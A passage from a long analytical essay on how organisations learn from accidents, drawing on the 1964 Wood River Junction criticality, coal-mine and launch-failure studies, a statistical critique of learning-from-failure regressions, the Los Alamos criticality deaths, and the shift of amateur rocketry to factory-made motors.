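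None of the nine operators had ever handled nuclear material, and most had little experience of chemical work. Six had joined in February, the month before the plant opened, and three came later. One of the three shift supervisors was also new to nuclear materials. Before opening, the company showed safety films and held discussions for the staff it had already hired. Later arrivals got a day of general safety instruction, then learned on the job from their supervisors, and they could take the manual home to read. Nobody tested what they knew, according to the Division of Compliance's *Compliance Investigation Report* (1964), which the commission's own inspectors wrote.

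The company did employ people with the right skills. The plant superintendent had spent ten years at another uranium works. The manager responsible for nuclear safety had nine years' experience and had taken a course on the subject at Oak Ridge, but he worked in Missouri. He visited twice in January 1964, while the plant was still under construction, and apparently not again until after the accident.

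The plant opened on 16 March. By early April staff had begun washing uranium out of the used solvent in narrow bottles, a procedure the licence did not cover. On 16 July, with an unusually large amount of solvent waiting, a supervisor let an operator use a much wider tank, provided that the solvent contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium. McLaughlin and colleagues report that over the next eight days two operators each used the tank to wash 10 to 12 bottles of solvent.

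The tank was safe with such weak liquid, so the supervisor's condition was sensible, but it protected people only if they knew what was in each bottle. A narrow vessel would have been safe even if a bottle was mislabelled. The plant was bad at labelling. Solvent on the outside of the bottles stopped gummed labels, and later adhesive tape, from sticking. Staff then attached tags with rubber bands, but the tags came off easily when someone lifted a full bottle. Tags also began to run short, so operators crossed out old entries and used the same tag six or seven times.

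On 23 July an evaporator broke down, and staff cleaning it found a plug of uranium crystals in a pipe. They dissolved the crystals, drained the liquid into bottles identical to those for used solvent, and labelled the bottles correctly. The liquid's uranium concentration was more than 200 times the supervisor's limit.

Robert Peabody, a 37-year-old operator, came on shift the next afternoon. He asked his supervisor whether he needed to wash any solvent, and the supervisor said no. He fetched a bottle anyway, perhaps because he wanted an empty one, and carried it up to the tank. Investigators found its label on the floor near the cart he had used. At 6:06 p.m., when he had poured in nearly all of the liquid, light flashed and some of the solution hit the ceiling, 12 feet up. He ran out of the building. He had received about 10,000 rad, ten times the dose of the Mayak operator who lost his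 legs, and he died 49 hours later.

About an hour and a half after the flash, the superintendent and the shift supervisor went back in to drain the tank. The superintendent switched off the stirrer, and the liquid changed shape as it stopped swirling. This apparently started another chain reaction as the two men were leaving the room. They did not notice, because the alarm was still sounding from the first one. They went on draining the tank, and the superintendent later returned to restart the stirrer. Nobody realised what had happened until specialists estimated the men's doses, at about 60 and 100 rad. The superintendent was the most experienced person at the plant, but his years of ordinary uranium work had not prepared him for this emergency.

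This accident shows that an organisation can have a lesson on paper and in its equipment without the staff on shift being able to use it. The licence application stated that no uranium would go into that tank, and the commission's letter of 5 March, which came with the licence, pointed out the ban on unapproved changes. The supervisor who allowed the change did not realise that the licence forbade it. The supervisors did not tell the superintendent about the new method, the main shift log did not mention it, and the superintendent did not regularly read the supervisors' logs. Cohen and Levinthal stressed that an organisation's capacity to learn depends on how well knowledge moves within it as well as on what its experts know, and in this case the people who could have recognised the danger never heard about the change.

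### Hurry, and inspectors who arrive late

Because all dangerous work happens under some pressure, blaming pressure for an accident is more convincing when the record shows that haste changed what people did. At Wood River Junction, a backlog led staff to replace narrow bottles with a wide tank. The backlog explains why the tank was in use, but not why Peabody poured the last bottle into it, since the supervisor had just told him that the work was unnecessary. In Singapore, an institute for insect-borne diseases took on SARS during an emergency, at the request of other scientists, and by June people were also working on tuberculosis in the same room. American officials licensed the 1955 polio vaccine within a day, under political pressure, according to Dhawan and colleagues. The published accounts of the Beijing outbreak give much less explanation of why the institute didn't test its material.

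Pressure is especially dangerous for a new entrant because it is strongest at the start, when staff know least and outsiders have seen least of their work. The Atomic Energy Commission examined United Nuclear's plans in detail before issuing the licence, but its inspectors did not visit in the 131 days between the plant's opening and the accident. During that time, staff invented the practice that killed Peabody.

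An earlier visit might not have helped. An inspector who came on a random one of the 131 days would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing staff use the wide tank for solvent, because they had done so for only eight days before the day of the accident. The chance of arriving while they were washing solvent in bottles, which they had done since early April, was roughly 80 per cent. An inspector who noticed this unlicensed work could have stopped it, or sent it for a safety review before anyone thought of using the tank. But an inspector who read only the main log would have missed it. Noticing it would have required watching the work or questioning the operators, which officials could not do because they visited Tokaimura only when the plant was idle.

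A fixed date is a poor way to decide when to check a new plant. The clearest warning at Wood River Junction came in the first weeks, when the solvent wore out far sooner than planned. If the licence had required the company to stop and call in its nuclear safety manager whenever the process departed that far from the plan, he would have had to return in April, more than three months before the accident. Such a rule still relies on inexperienced staff to recognise a serious departure from the plan, and these supervisors had already missed a written ban on unapproved changes. A specialist who stayed at the plant for its first months would have been a better safeguard, but companies usually have few such people and need them elsewhere.

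After the accident, the commission charged United Nuclear with 14 violations but imposed no fines, according to a local news account on the website Revitalization (2016). The company might have taken the licence more seriously if it had expected a penalty, but a fine after the accident would have come too late to stop the supervisor, who didn't know that he was breaking the licence.

Supervision of the SARS laboratories was looser still. WHO could recommend precautions but had no power to enforce them, and Singapore had no national law that set standards for laboratories like the institute's. Staff had been handling SARS in the institute's BSL-3 laboratory for more than four months by the time the review panel inspected it. The panel told the institute to keep the laboratory closed until it passed a new audit, and asked Singapore for national legislation, yearly certification and regular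 audits. In its July 2004 statement on the Beijing outbreak, WHO urged member states to review and strengthen their biosafety standards, and said national programmes were likely to include legislation and a system for accrediting laboratories.

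## Measuring whether organisations learn from accidents, and how fast they forget

An audit can confirm that a laboratory changed its practice after an accident, but not that the change will last once the people who made it leave. Kletz thought such changes usually would not last. In his 1993 book *Lessons from Disasters*, which Mellin and Bond quote in *Learning Lessons from Accidents*, he wrote that individuals learn and then leave, "taking their knowledge with them, and the organisation as a whole forgets".

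If he was right, a lesson should last about as long as the staff who remember the accident stay. American mines were losing 37 per cent of their workers a year in the late 2000s. If workers left at random, about 40 per cent of those present at an accident would remain after two years, and about 10 per cent after five. The real shares would probably be higher, because recent recruits tend to leave first.

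Mellin and Bond wanted companies to keep lessons somewhere other than in people's memories. Their example is an engineer designing a column to distil ethylene oxide, a chemical he has not worked with before. A good accident database would show him nine explosions in such columns, but only if he thought to look. To warn newcomers who would not know to look, they proposed that design software underline the words "distillation column" and "ethylene oxide" in red, as a word processor marks a spelling mistake, and link them to the accident records.

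### Fatal accidents in American coal mines

To test Kletz's argument, researchers need records of many similar sites over many years. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University used federal records of 20,864 American coal mines from 1983 to 2006, which included 938 fatal accidents. He concluded in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) that mining organisations learned from their own disasters and those of others.

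According to a news release from Brigham Young University, a mine that had a fatal accident was about 85 per cent less likely to have another in the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as it had been before the accident. A minor accident made a fatal one 7 per cent less likely, but only for a year.

The 85 per cent figure does not apply to other mines. A fatal accident reduced the likelihood of another at any mine in the country by only 2.5 to 3 per cent. Researchers call this "vicarious learning", meaning a change in one organisation's safety record caused by accidents elsewhere. The effect of each accident was small, but there were about 39 fatal accidents a year to learn from.

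The effect on other mines was strongest after three or four years, probably because regulators had tightened the rules by then. The mines' operators may have been complying with new rules rather than remembering an accident. That would help newcomers, because the rules also bind mines that open later, even if their staff have never heard of the accident.

The 85 per cent figure is probably less precise than it looks. Madsen says an average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. At that rate, the mines that had the 938 accidents would together have had only seven or eight more in the two years after each accident, and an 85 per cent fall would reduce that to about one. Mines with fatal accidents are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the true numbers would be higher, but the estimate still depends on a modest difference between the expected and actual number of accidents.

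Madsen's data could not show why the mines became safer or why the improvement faded. He guessed that a death reminds miners to follow precautions they already have, and that the reminder is lost as people leave. This fits Kletz's argument, but the improvement could also have faded because the same people stayed and became careless.

### Airlines and rockets

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They asked whether airlines learned more when their past accidents had varied causes. One executive told them about two accidents at his airline within a year. In one, a pilot had taken off without removing ice from the aircraft. In the other, mechanics had forgotten to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The airline found that pressure to leave on time had contributed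 to both only when it looked for a connection.

Airlines whose accidents had varied causes had fewer accidents later, but this held mainly for specialist airlines, which had simpler operations. Generalist airlines learned instead from outside sources, including other airlines' experience. If the same holds in other industries, newcomers are at a disadvantage, because they usually begin with a single product or process and so resemble the specialists, which learned mostly from their own accidents.

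Even the generalists did not learn every lesson available to them. British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on its Concorde aircraft in 1995. Investigators of the fatal Air France Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France, the only other airline flying Concorde at the time, had not made them.

Rockets are useful for this kind of research because they fail often and in public. *Failing to learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) covered orbital launches from 1957 to 2004 and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, with little significant learning from success. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai said that knowledge from failure lasted for years, while knowledge from success was often fleeting.

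Desai's example was the American space shuttle. On a flight of the shuttle Atlantis, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster rocket. The mission went ahead, NASA treated it as a success, and managers did little to investigate. In 2003 insulation struck the shuttle Columbia, which was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. A major investigation followed and made 29 recommendations. Researchers who sort launches into successes and failures will usually count a flight like the Atlantis one as a success too, so some apparent failures to learn from success are failures to learn from near misses.

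*Take Your Time* (Desai and Madsen, 2022), a later study of launches up to 2017, found that organisations generally learned more when they launched in quick succession. A slower pace was better when the activity was new or complex, or when the launch came soon after a failure. Both conditions often apply to a new entrant's early launches.

### A method that finds learning in random numbers

Many of these studies use much the same calculation, called a regression, which looks for the combination of factors that best fits the record. For launches, it can be written like this:

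Y = a + bS + cF + e

Y is 1 if a launch fails and 0 if it succeeds. S and F are the numbers of earlier successful and failed launches the organisation has had. e stands for chance, and researchers usually add other factors such as the year. They then find the values of a, b and c that best fit the data. If c is −0.02, each earlier failure is associated with a two-percentage-point lower probability of failure, which researchers interpret as learning from failure.

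*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) makes the strongest objection to this method, which is that it finds learning where there is none. The researchers simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of what had happened before, six of which failed. In the regression, each failure appeared to cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, about three times the true risk.

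They then repeated the simulation 1,000 times. When there is no real effect, a sound test should produce a statistically significant result about 5 per cent of the time. The standard method did so in roughly half the simulations or more.

For example, suppose a firm has made ten launches and only the fourth failed. Its failure rate is one in four up to and including that failure, and zero in six afterwards. This drop is not evidence that the firm learned, because any firm with exactly one failure has only successes after it, even if the outcome of each launch is random.

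Fitting the equation to these ten launches gives c as about −0.52 and b as about +0.07. Taken literally, these values mean that the one failure reduced the chance of another by 52 percentage points and that each success made failure more likely.

The same pattern recurs in firms with several failures. If a researcher groups a firm's launches by the number of earlier failures, each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, except the last group, which usually contains no failure. The failure always comes when the group's count of successes is highest, so successes appear to raise the risk of failure. The next group starts with successes again, and the equation's predicted risk can fall back only if the extra failure appears to reduce it.

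Running totals also make the test of statistical significance unreliable, because the test assumes that the influence of old events fades. In a running total, a failure from 1957 counts as much in 2004 as it did the day after it happened. Researchers therefore calculate the wrong margin of error, and chance patterns look significant too often.

The researchers also tried the method on American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. With the real outcomes, each earlier death at a hospital seemed to lower the risk by about 0.18 percentage points. When they replaced those outcomes with random ones, the apparent reduction was about 0.35 points, roughly twice as large.

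Their alternative is to count only the failures among the last few attempts. In simulations, this method detected learning when, and only when, they had built it in. They applied it to more than 111,000 transplants between 1989 and 2011. After a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same hospital was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day. The average risk was about 1.1 per cent. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

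Transplant teams may still learn from deaths. A hospital may take months to review a death and change its procedures, so a test of the next few operations would miss the improvement. The rise after a death might also reflect a temporary problem, such as a shortage of experienced staff, that affected both patients.

### Which findings survive

Madsen and Desai's finding about rockets is the hardest to rely on. The critique lists it among the studies that used a similar method, and the method's error produces the pattern they reported, in which organisations seem to learn from failures but not from successes. They report how long experience kept its value, so they must have allowed for its decline in at least part of their analysis, and that may have reduced the problem. Organisations may well learn more from failures, but this study is weak evidence that they do.

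The critique also lists the airline study, but the study's finding about other airlines' experience is less open to the criticism, because an airline's own record does not determine when its competitors have accidents. However, aircraft and training improved while the industry's accidents were accumulating, and it is difficult to separate the effects of those improvements from the effect of other airlines' experience.

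Madsen's coal-mine study is not on the critique's list, and this kind of error does not easily explain why the effect faded. A mine with exactly one fatal accident on record has none in either the first or the sixth year afterwards, so the error should make the improvement look permanent. Madsen found instead that the danger came back, so his evidence that mines forget is stronger than his evidence of how much they had learned.

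*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) tracks mines after individual disasters instead of using running totals. It covers 2000 to 2014, defines a disaster as an accident that killed at least five people, and follows the other mines in the same state. In the second year after a disaster, deaths per hour worked at those mines were 80 per cent below average and less serious accidents were 18 per cent below. The mines also produced 11 per cent less coal per hour, which suggests that they really had changed how they worked.

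This is the best evidence here that organisations learn from others' accidents. The researchers left out the mine that had the disaster, so the one-failure problem cannot arise. They also checked whether mines had already been changing before the disaster, and mostly found that they had not. But such disasters are rare, so the figures depend on what happened in a few states.

The two coal studies differ on the effect of a mine's own accidents. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that after a death, less serious accidents at the same mine fell by 14 per cent, but severe ones did not change significantly, even though inspectors came more often. Severe accidents are so rare at a single mine that an improvement could be hard to detect. Even so, Madsen's 85 per cent is not an established figure.

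The changes after a disaster were also expensive. Using standard estimates of the value of preventing deaths and injuries, Gowrisankaran and colleagues calculated that the lost production was worth about two and a half times as much as the added safety. Managers who agree have a reason to let the extra care lapse once public attention has moved on, even if they remember the disaster. The study followed mines for only two years, so it cannot show whether managers let this happen.

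A safe organisation may also forget because it has few accidents to remind it. Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* simulates firms whose attention to safety grows after a serious error and then fades. Simulated firms that cared more about safety had fewer errors and so built up less knowledge from them. The model contains no new data, but its result is consistent with the chemical fire at the American factory, where few operators remembered the earlier fires.

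### First launches of new rockets

Launch records allow a comparison between newcomers and veterans, which none of these studies makes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches, so it must estimate how likely a rocket that has never flown is to fail. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives worldwide figures for new rockets from 1980 to 2002. Developers that had never had a successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. If experience made no difference, newcomers would do this badly by chance about one time in 40.

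The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) covers the same period and reports that 73 per cent of newcomers' first flights failed, compared with 33 per cent of veterans'. On second flights the rates were 57 and 38 per cent. By the third flight the newcomers' rate had fallen to 33 per cent, partly because companies that had failed gave up. Their departure can lower the average failure rate even if no company learns anything.

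More recent figures suggest that "newcomer" is too broad a category. The FAA's 2025 draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, includes an example based on the first two flights of new rockets from new operators. Of these 67 flights, 19 failed (28 per cent), which is no worse than the veterans' record for 1980 to 2002. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures do not count quite the same flights.

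The draft divides the new operators into three groups, according to whether they had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. The highest-risk group failed 10 times in 14, while the other two together failed 9 times in 53. The highest-risk group is probably what the draft elsewhere calls brand-new developers, which have no previous experience and use a new engine. A company can apparently avoid much of the newcomer's disadvantage by starting with experienced rocket builders or an engine that has already flown.

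Several newcomers have failed recently, though no complete count of first launches up to 2026 is available. According to Kulu (2025), the American company ABL lost its first rocket in 2023. Relativity Space, which had raised more than $1.3 billion, cancelled its Terran-1 rocket after a partial failure the same year. KAIROS, a small Japanese rocket, exploded on its first flight in March 2024. Isar Aerospace in Europe and Gilmour Space in Australia both failed to reach orbit on their first attempts in 2025. For comparison, Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* counts eight failures among all 259 orbital launches in 2024, or about 3 per cent.

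The pattern has exceptions among both new and experienced launch companies. Blue Origin had never launched anything into orbit before its New Glenn rocket succeeded on its first attempt in January 2025, according to Payload's *Q1 2025 global orbital launch attempts by country* (2025). The Space Review (2026) reports that New Glenn later failed on its third flight. Europe's Ariane 6, which comes from a decades-old family of rockets, had a partial failure on its first flight. A fault in February had already grounded the Vulcan rocket of United Launch Alliance, one of the most experienced launch companies in the world, before New Glenn's failure.

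Rocket failures are also a poor guide to accidents that kill people. According to the FAA's draft, some developers "fail fast", launching early and fixing whatever goes wrong, and their first flights fail more often. The newcomers' high failure rate is therefore partly a choice. They can accept more failures because their rockets usually carry no people and fly over empty areas, whereas a laboratory cannot test its precautions by letting a virus escape.

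### Experienced staff in Canadian laboratories

Canada confirmed nine laboratory infections between 2016 and 2021. El Jaouhari and colleagues found that most of the people infected had a high level of education, many years of laboratory experience or both, and suggested that inexperience may not be a risk factor.

The individual cases support this only weakly. The researchers knew how much experience eight of the nine people had. Four had less than five years, two had five to ten, one had ten to twenty, and one had more than twenty. The last was a laboratory aide who did maintenance work, so their long service can't be counted as long practice in handling germs.

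Interpreting these cases also requires knowing how many newcomers and how many experienced people work in laboratories, which nobody has counted. If a fifth of all staff had less than five years' experience, four infections out of eight would put their infection rate at four times that of their colleagues. If four-fifths did, their rate would be a quarter of their colleagues'. Experienced workers may also do more of the dangerous tasks. The nine cases show that experienced people catch infections too, but not whether newcomers are at greater risk.

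### Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946

Los Alamos, like Mayak with its seven accidents in processing plants, had an accident and then repeated it. McLaughlin and colleagues describe both. On 21 August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy tungsten carbide bricks around a ball of plutonium, by hand and without a colleague to help him. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, so each one brought it closer to a chain reaction. His instruments showed that the next brick would be one too many, but he dropped it onto the pile as he pulled it away, and he died in September.

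Nine months after the accident, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same plutonium. He had placed two half-shells of beryllium, another metal that reflects neutrons, around the plutonium and was using the blade of a screwdriver to keep them from closing completely. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin received a much larger dose than Daghlian and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room were also exposed to radiation.

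Slotin was among the most experienced people in the world at this work, and he knew what had happened to Daghlian. The accident had happened in his own laboratory, so secrecy had not kept the lesson from him, and too little time had passed for the staff to forget it. He may have thought that he was more skilful or that his arrangement was safer, but his accident can be explained without assuming so. In both experiments a slip of the hand was enough to start the reaction, and knowing about the first accident did not make a slip less likely.

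Slotin's status as a veteran is debatable, because nobody had worked with kilograms of plutonium before the mid-1940s and so even the leading experts had only a few years' practice. But he was plainly not new to this experiment, and better training or a longer report on Daghlian's death would have taught him little.

After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped its staff from putting such assemblies together by hand. They ran the experiments by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. Some later experiments also went out of control, but none seriously hurt anyone. The distance protected staff equally, whether or not they had heard of Daghlian or Slotin.

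## Amateur rocketry: warnings, bans and factory-made motors

Model rocketry protects beginners much as remote control protected the experimenters at Los Alamos. A hobbyist buys a small factory-made motor and never mixes or loads propellant, so he can fly a rocket safely without knowing how home-made motors used to injure people.

### The rush after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and thousands of American teenagers started building rockets. One was Homer Hickam, a 14-year-old in West Virginia who later worked for NASA. In Smithsonian Magazine's *The Big Creek Missile Agency*, he recalls that manuals were scarce, so he and his friends copied their first design from a magazine illustration. The rocket blew up his mother's fence. Their first 11 rockets failed. Any rocket engineer could have told the boys that the casing had to withstand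 pressure and that the hole in the base had to be the right size, but they learned the first by dodging shrapnel and the second by trial and error.

Hickam's group escaped injury, moved to a disused mine dump and got help from a teacher and a machinist. Others were less lucky. *These Rocketeers Play Safe* (Brown, Popular Mechanics, 1958) describes a rocket made from water pipe that exploded in Texas and permanently disfigured its 14-year-old builder. In New England, two youngsters nearly died of burns when a "dead" rocket reignited. *The Young Rocketeers*, in Time, describes two more Texan teenagers who went back to look at their rocket after it stopped burning. It exploded, but they had only minor injuries.

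Time's 1966 article *Birds in the Hand* gives the most alarming injury figure, an estimate from the National Association of Rocketry, the main American organisation for the hobby. The association estimated that in 1958, home-made rockets were killing or maiming one in seven of the children and other untrained people who tried to mix fuel and fire one. The article doesn't explain how the association reached this figure. Nobody had a list of people building rockets in garages, so the association must have guessed how many there were. It was also promoting a safer alternative, which gave it a reason to believe a high figure. Serious injuries were clearly happening, but the rate is unknown.

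### Bans, army ranges and strict clubs

In April 1958 The Press (1958), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the US National Safety Council wanted an immediate ban on all amateur rocket building. Connecticut banned it. The American Rocket Society, whose members were professional scientists and engineers, was "flatly opposed" to the hobby, according to Science and Mechanics' *Firing Rockets*, published that October.

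The society had itself started as an amateur club. Scientific American's *The Amateur Scientist* (1957) describes how seven men founded it in New York in 1930. Members tested rockets on other people's land, sometimes without permission, and often left just before the police arrived. Four members later started a company whose engine powered the first aircraft to fly faster than sound. They could speak about the dangers from experience, but a teenager might reasonably notice that the hobby had not hurt their careers.

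English law also barred lay people from experimenting with rockets, so the British Interplanetary Society published a journal instead. Neither magazine gives injury figures for Connecticut or England, which makes it hard to judge whether the bans worked. A ban probably deters a respectable society more than a boy building rockets in a garage, and it gives him a reason not to ask an adult for help.

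Some members of the American Rocket Society ignored its official position. Charles Parkin, an Army engineer and vice president of his local chapter, designed a test stand for high school students in Virginia and worked with their teachers. Students from Oklahoma City fired a rocket to 5,200 feet at Fort Sill, where Army experts supervised the loading and launch. Such programmes gave beginners an expert to watch them work, which the operators at Wood River Junction had lacked. But they needed a military range and officers with spare time, so they could reach only a small share of the teenagers involved in amateur rocketry.

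The Reaction Research Society, founded in southern California in 1943, supervised its own launches. At its site in the Mojave Desert, spectators sheltered in trenches behind earth banks about 300 metres from the launch pad. The society used a siren and coloured flags to signal whether a rocket was loaded or armed. If a rocket misfired, everyone had to stay where they were. The society and the neighbouring Pacific Rocket Society also designed a control panel with a removable plug. Whoever connected the igniter pocketed the plug before walking out to the rocket, so nobody in the control building could fire it while he was there. At the Pacific society, a committee inspected each rocket two weeks before launch and opened any that it suspected of containing a dangerous "secret" fuel.

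In the instruction manual *Micrograin Rockets*, Humphreys credits strict supervision by experienced members for the absence of injuries at both clubs. Brown reports that the Reaction Research Society had tested or flown more than 300 rockets in 15 years without an accident.

That record is impressive only if the clubs would otherwise have had accidents. If the one-in-seven estimate was right and a typical backyard builder fired ten rockets, each firing had about a 1.5 per cent chance of killing or maiming him. A club with the same risk would have had only a 1 per cent chance of getting through 300 firings unharmed, or about a one in five chance if the typical builder fired thirty rockets. The record therefore suggests that the club was safer than the backyards, but the estimate is doubtful and the club was made up of people willing to obey its rules.

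The society's 18-year-old president, Calvin VanWagner, told Brown that members could have looked up in a minute what took them days to learn in the desert, but "that's no real achievement". Members like him wanted to find things out for themselves, so more accident reports would not have given them what they wanted. The club let them repeat old mistakes while sheltered behind concrete, but its site was 120 miles from Los Angeles, and most American teenagers had nothing like it nearby.

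### Buying the dangerous part

Harry Stine had run range operations for the Navy at the White Sands missile range, according to the Museum of Flight's *Harry Stine*. Gizmodo's *The Dangerous Origins of Model Rocketry* describes how questions from young people who wanted to build rockets made him worry about their safety, and he wrote a magazine article about it in 1957. Orville Carlisle, a Nebraska shoe-shop owner who knew about fireworks, had already designed a small rocket with a replaceable motor, and the two men began selling such rockets. Vernon Estes, who founded Estes Industries in 1958, then mass-produced the motors.

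Stine's early safety code did not ban home-made motors. *Be Smart! Be Safe!* (Stine, 1958) set out 15 rules for readers of a modelling magazine. They could make a motor only after careful research in a library and with help and supervision from an adult such as a science teacher. Stine pointed out that engineers read about other people's work to avoid repeating their mistakes, and he called readers who couldn't find any information lazy. He gave a reason for every rule, because "it does no good to tell somebody not to do something" without telling him why. The operators at Chernobyl were not given the reason for their control-rod rule.

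Under this version of the code, a teenager still had to find the lessons of earlier accidents, believe they applied to him and have the skill to follow them. By 1966 the association's code called for factory-made motors, and most of that burden was gone. The association's leaflet *Sport Rocketry* (2014) states that no hobbyist is "required or allowed" to mix or load propellant.

A factory-made motor protects buyers who know no chemistry from the accidents that come from mixing fuel or packing it too tightly, much as the narrow vessels in nuclear plants prevented a chain reaction even when the log was wrong. Buyers also got this protection without any effort, because a small motor cost as little as 25 cents in 1966 and was easier to use than a home-made one.

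Factory production also lets other people check the motor. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety Information* describes a programme that tests motors before certifying them, tests them again periodically and collects reports of malfunctions. A manufacturer can also recall a faulty product, which nobody could do with the designs that teenagers were inventing in 1958. In 2007 Estes recalled a rocket kit after one reported injury, because part of it could come loose and stop the parachute from opening, according to the CPSC's *Risk of Impact Injury Prompts Recall of Estes-Cox Model Rockets* (2007).

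Light materials limit the harm when a motor does fail. The rockets are mostly paper, wood and plastic, and the association's director told Time in 1966 that if a motor exploded, "you get nothing but confetti". This matters because model rockets are not especially reliable. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (2017) reports that the association's safety committee reviewed more than 20,000 flight reports from 2006 to 2010 and found that 8.5 per cent of flights failed. Three-quarters of the failures involved the parachute or other recovery equipment. Burst motors were about 6 per cent of failures, or one flight in 200.

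The association estimates that hobbyists make 12 million flights a year. If the same rates applied to all of them, about a million flights would fail and about 60,000 motors would burst each year. A hobby with that many failures could not have a good safety record if its safety depended on rockets working properly.

The third protection was the safety code, which comes with every kit and motor, so a beginner gets the rules at the same time as the hazard. Estes' *Solid Propellant Model Rocketry Safety Code* (1970) was a pledge for members of the company's rocketry programme to sign. Most states have also made a fire-safety code for model rockets law, and many landowners allow launches only if the flyers have insurance, which the association provides. A flyer who ignores the rules may therefore lose access to a launch site.

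Making rocket motors remained dangerous after the work moved to factories. On 27 March 1998 a flash fire at Quest Aerospace, which made motors for toy rockets, killed four workers and put a fifth in hospital. According to OSHA's *Accident Report Detail*, the fire was in the maintenance shop, and the workers' overalls may have made their injuries worse. The regulator fined the company for breaking safety rules. A few factories are much easier to inspect than thousands of garages, but one accident in a factory can kill several people.

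### Which deaths count

The National Association of Rocketry's 2014 leaflet claims well over 500 million flights without a single death "caused by the flight of a sport rocket". Nobody counts flights, and the total is presumably based on motor sales. Estes' *Is model rocketry safe* concedes that the exact number is impossible to know, but attributes more than 500 million launches to Estes motors alone. The association's current web page, *Rocket Safety*, still gives a total of over 500 million, although 12 million flights a year would have added more than 100 million since 2014.

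The words "caused by the flight" exclude people who died fetching their rockets. The association's 2017 briefing counts five people electrocuted in the previous 15 years while trying to retrieve rockets from power lines, none of them at launches run by the two national rocketry organisations. The 1970 pledge already included a promise never to attempt such a retrieval. The briefing warns organisers that they often overlook the danger because "the safety code prohibits it". Unlike a factory-made motor, which protects even people who never read the instructions, the rule about power lines works only if someone remembers it when an expensive rocket is caught in them.

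Deaths among factory workers are excluded too. In *FFT philosophical musings self regulation* (Kaplow), a hobbyist acknowledges that making the motors has killed several people but insists that manufacturing is not model rocketry. The association also puts home-made motors, and rockets built in breach of its code, in a separate category called amateur rocketry. This is a sensible way to decide who may fly at a club, but using it to count accidents makes the code look safer than it is, because some accidents that happen when people break the code are left out of the record.

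Even counting the electrocutions, the risk of death per flight is very low. Five deaths in 15 years, at 12 million flights a year, is one death per 36 million flights. The true rate may be several times higher, because the flight count is worldwide and the association may not hear of deaths abroad, but it would still be low.

In November 2015 a model rocket killed Michael Bentley, a 50-year-old scout leader, at an annual scout camp in the California desert. He and another adult had launched rockets side by side. While Bentley watched his own, the other rocket came down nose first without a parachute and hit him in the face. It was about four feet long, with a cardboard body and a plastic nose. The president of the National Association of Rocketry (2015) told members that both rockets had probably met the code's limits on weight and power, but that he couldn't say whether the organisers had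 followed the code. He expected some questions to remain unanswered because the police were not pursuing a criminal investigation.

The Associated Press' *Homemade Rocket Kills Man At Boy Scouts Event* (2015) called the rocket home-made, which could have helped the hobby to disown it. The hobby's association instead listed the death in its 2017 briefing as one caused by a model rocket.

There had been warnings, including a near miss at a national student contest in 2003, where the rules required commercial motors. The Space Review's *The young rocketeer’s guide to range safety* recounts that the upper stage of a rocket failed to fire, its parachute failed to open, and it landed a few metres from the spectators with its nose buried in the mud. The National Association of Rocketry's training slides, *Safety in Sport Rocketry*, include photographs of rockets that had narrowly missed people and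 vehicles. They also include a question about what it means when large rockets repeatedly land in the car park without hitting a car, to which the correct answer is "We may be flirting with disaster".

Building rockets from paper and plastic protects people well from a bursting motor but much less from a heavy rocket falling at speed. The modern code allows model rockets of up to 1.5 kilograms, and protection from those depends on organisers keeping people out of the way at every launch. After Bentley's death, the association's president advised organisers to appoint a spotter for every rocket in a race and to angle launchers away from crowds. He also asked members to help groups that were just starting.

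### Did injuries fall, or did the careful people leave?

A sceptic could argue that the code only separated cautious teenagers, who bought motors and joined clubs, from reckless ones, who went on building dangerous rockets that no longer counted as part of the hobby. The association's record would then look excellent even if as many people were getting hurt as before.

Whether total injuries fell depends on what the customers would have done without factory-made motors. Suppose that 10,000 teenagers were making their own motors, and that one in seven, or about 1,430, would be killed or maimed. If 9,000 of them switched to factory-made motors with almost no risk, the number would fall to about 143, even if the remaining 1,000 were no more careful than before. But if all the customers were children who would never have made a motor, the number would stay at about 1,430.

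Most customers were probably new to rocketry. By 1966, Estes was selling about $1.3 million of products a year. If the average customer spent ten dollars, that would be 130,000 people, far more than the "thousands" Brown described in 1958. The 500 million flights are therefore weak evidence of how many injuries the motors prevented. Still, the switch to factory-made motors would have mattered even if only a small fraction of customers would otherwise have made their own, and cheap motors that worked must have appealed to teenagers whose own rockets kept failing.

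Hospital records can't show whether factory-made motors reduced injuries. *Model rocket engine burn injuries*, by Lynch, Bellian and colleagues, found only 18 burns from model rocket sets and motors in an American injury database covering 1975 to 1992. The database draws on a sample of hospitals, so the national total was higher, and the study did not count eye injuries or cuts. There is also no comparable figure from the 1950s, and even if there were, injuries from home-made rockets might have fallen because excitement about Sputnik faded. Factory-made motors probably did reduce the total, because they gave teenagers an alternative to home-made rockets, which a ban does not, but nobody knows by how much.

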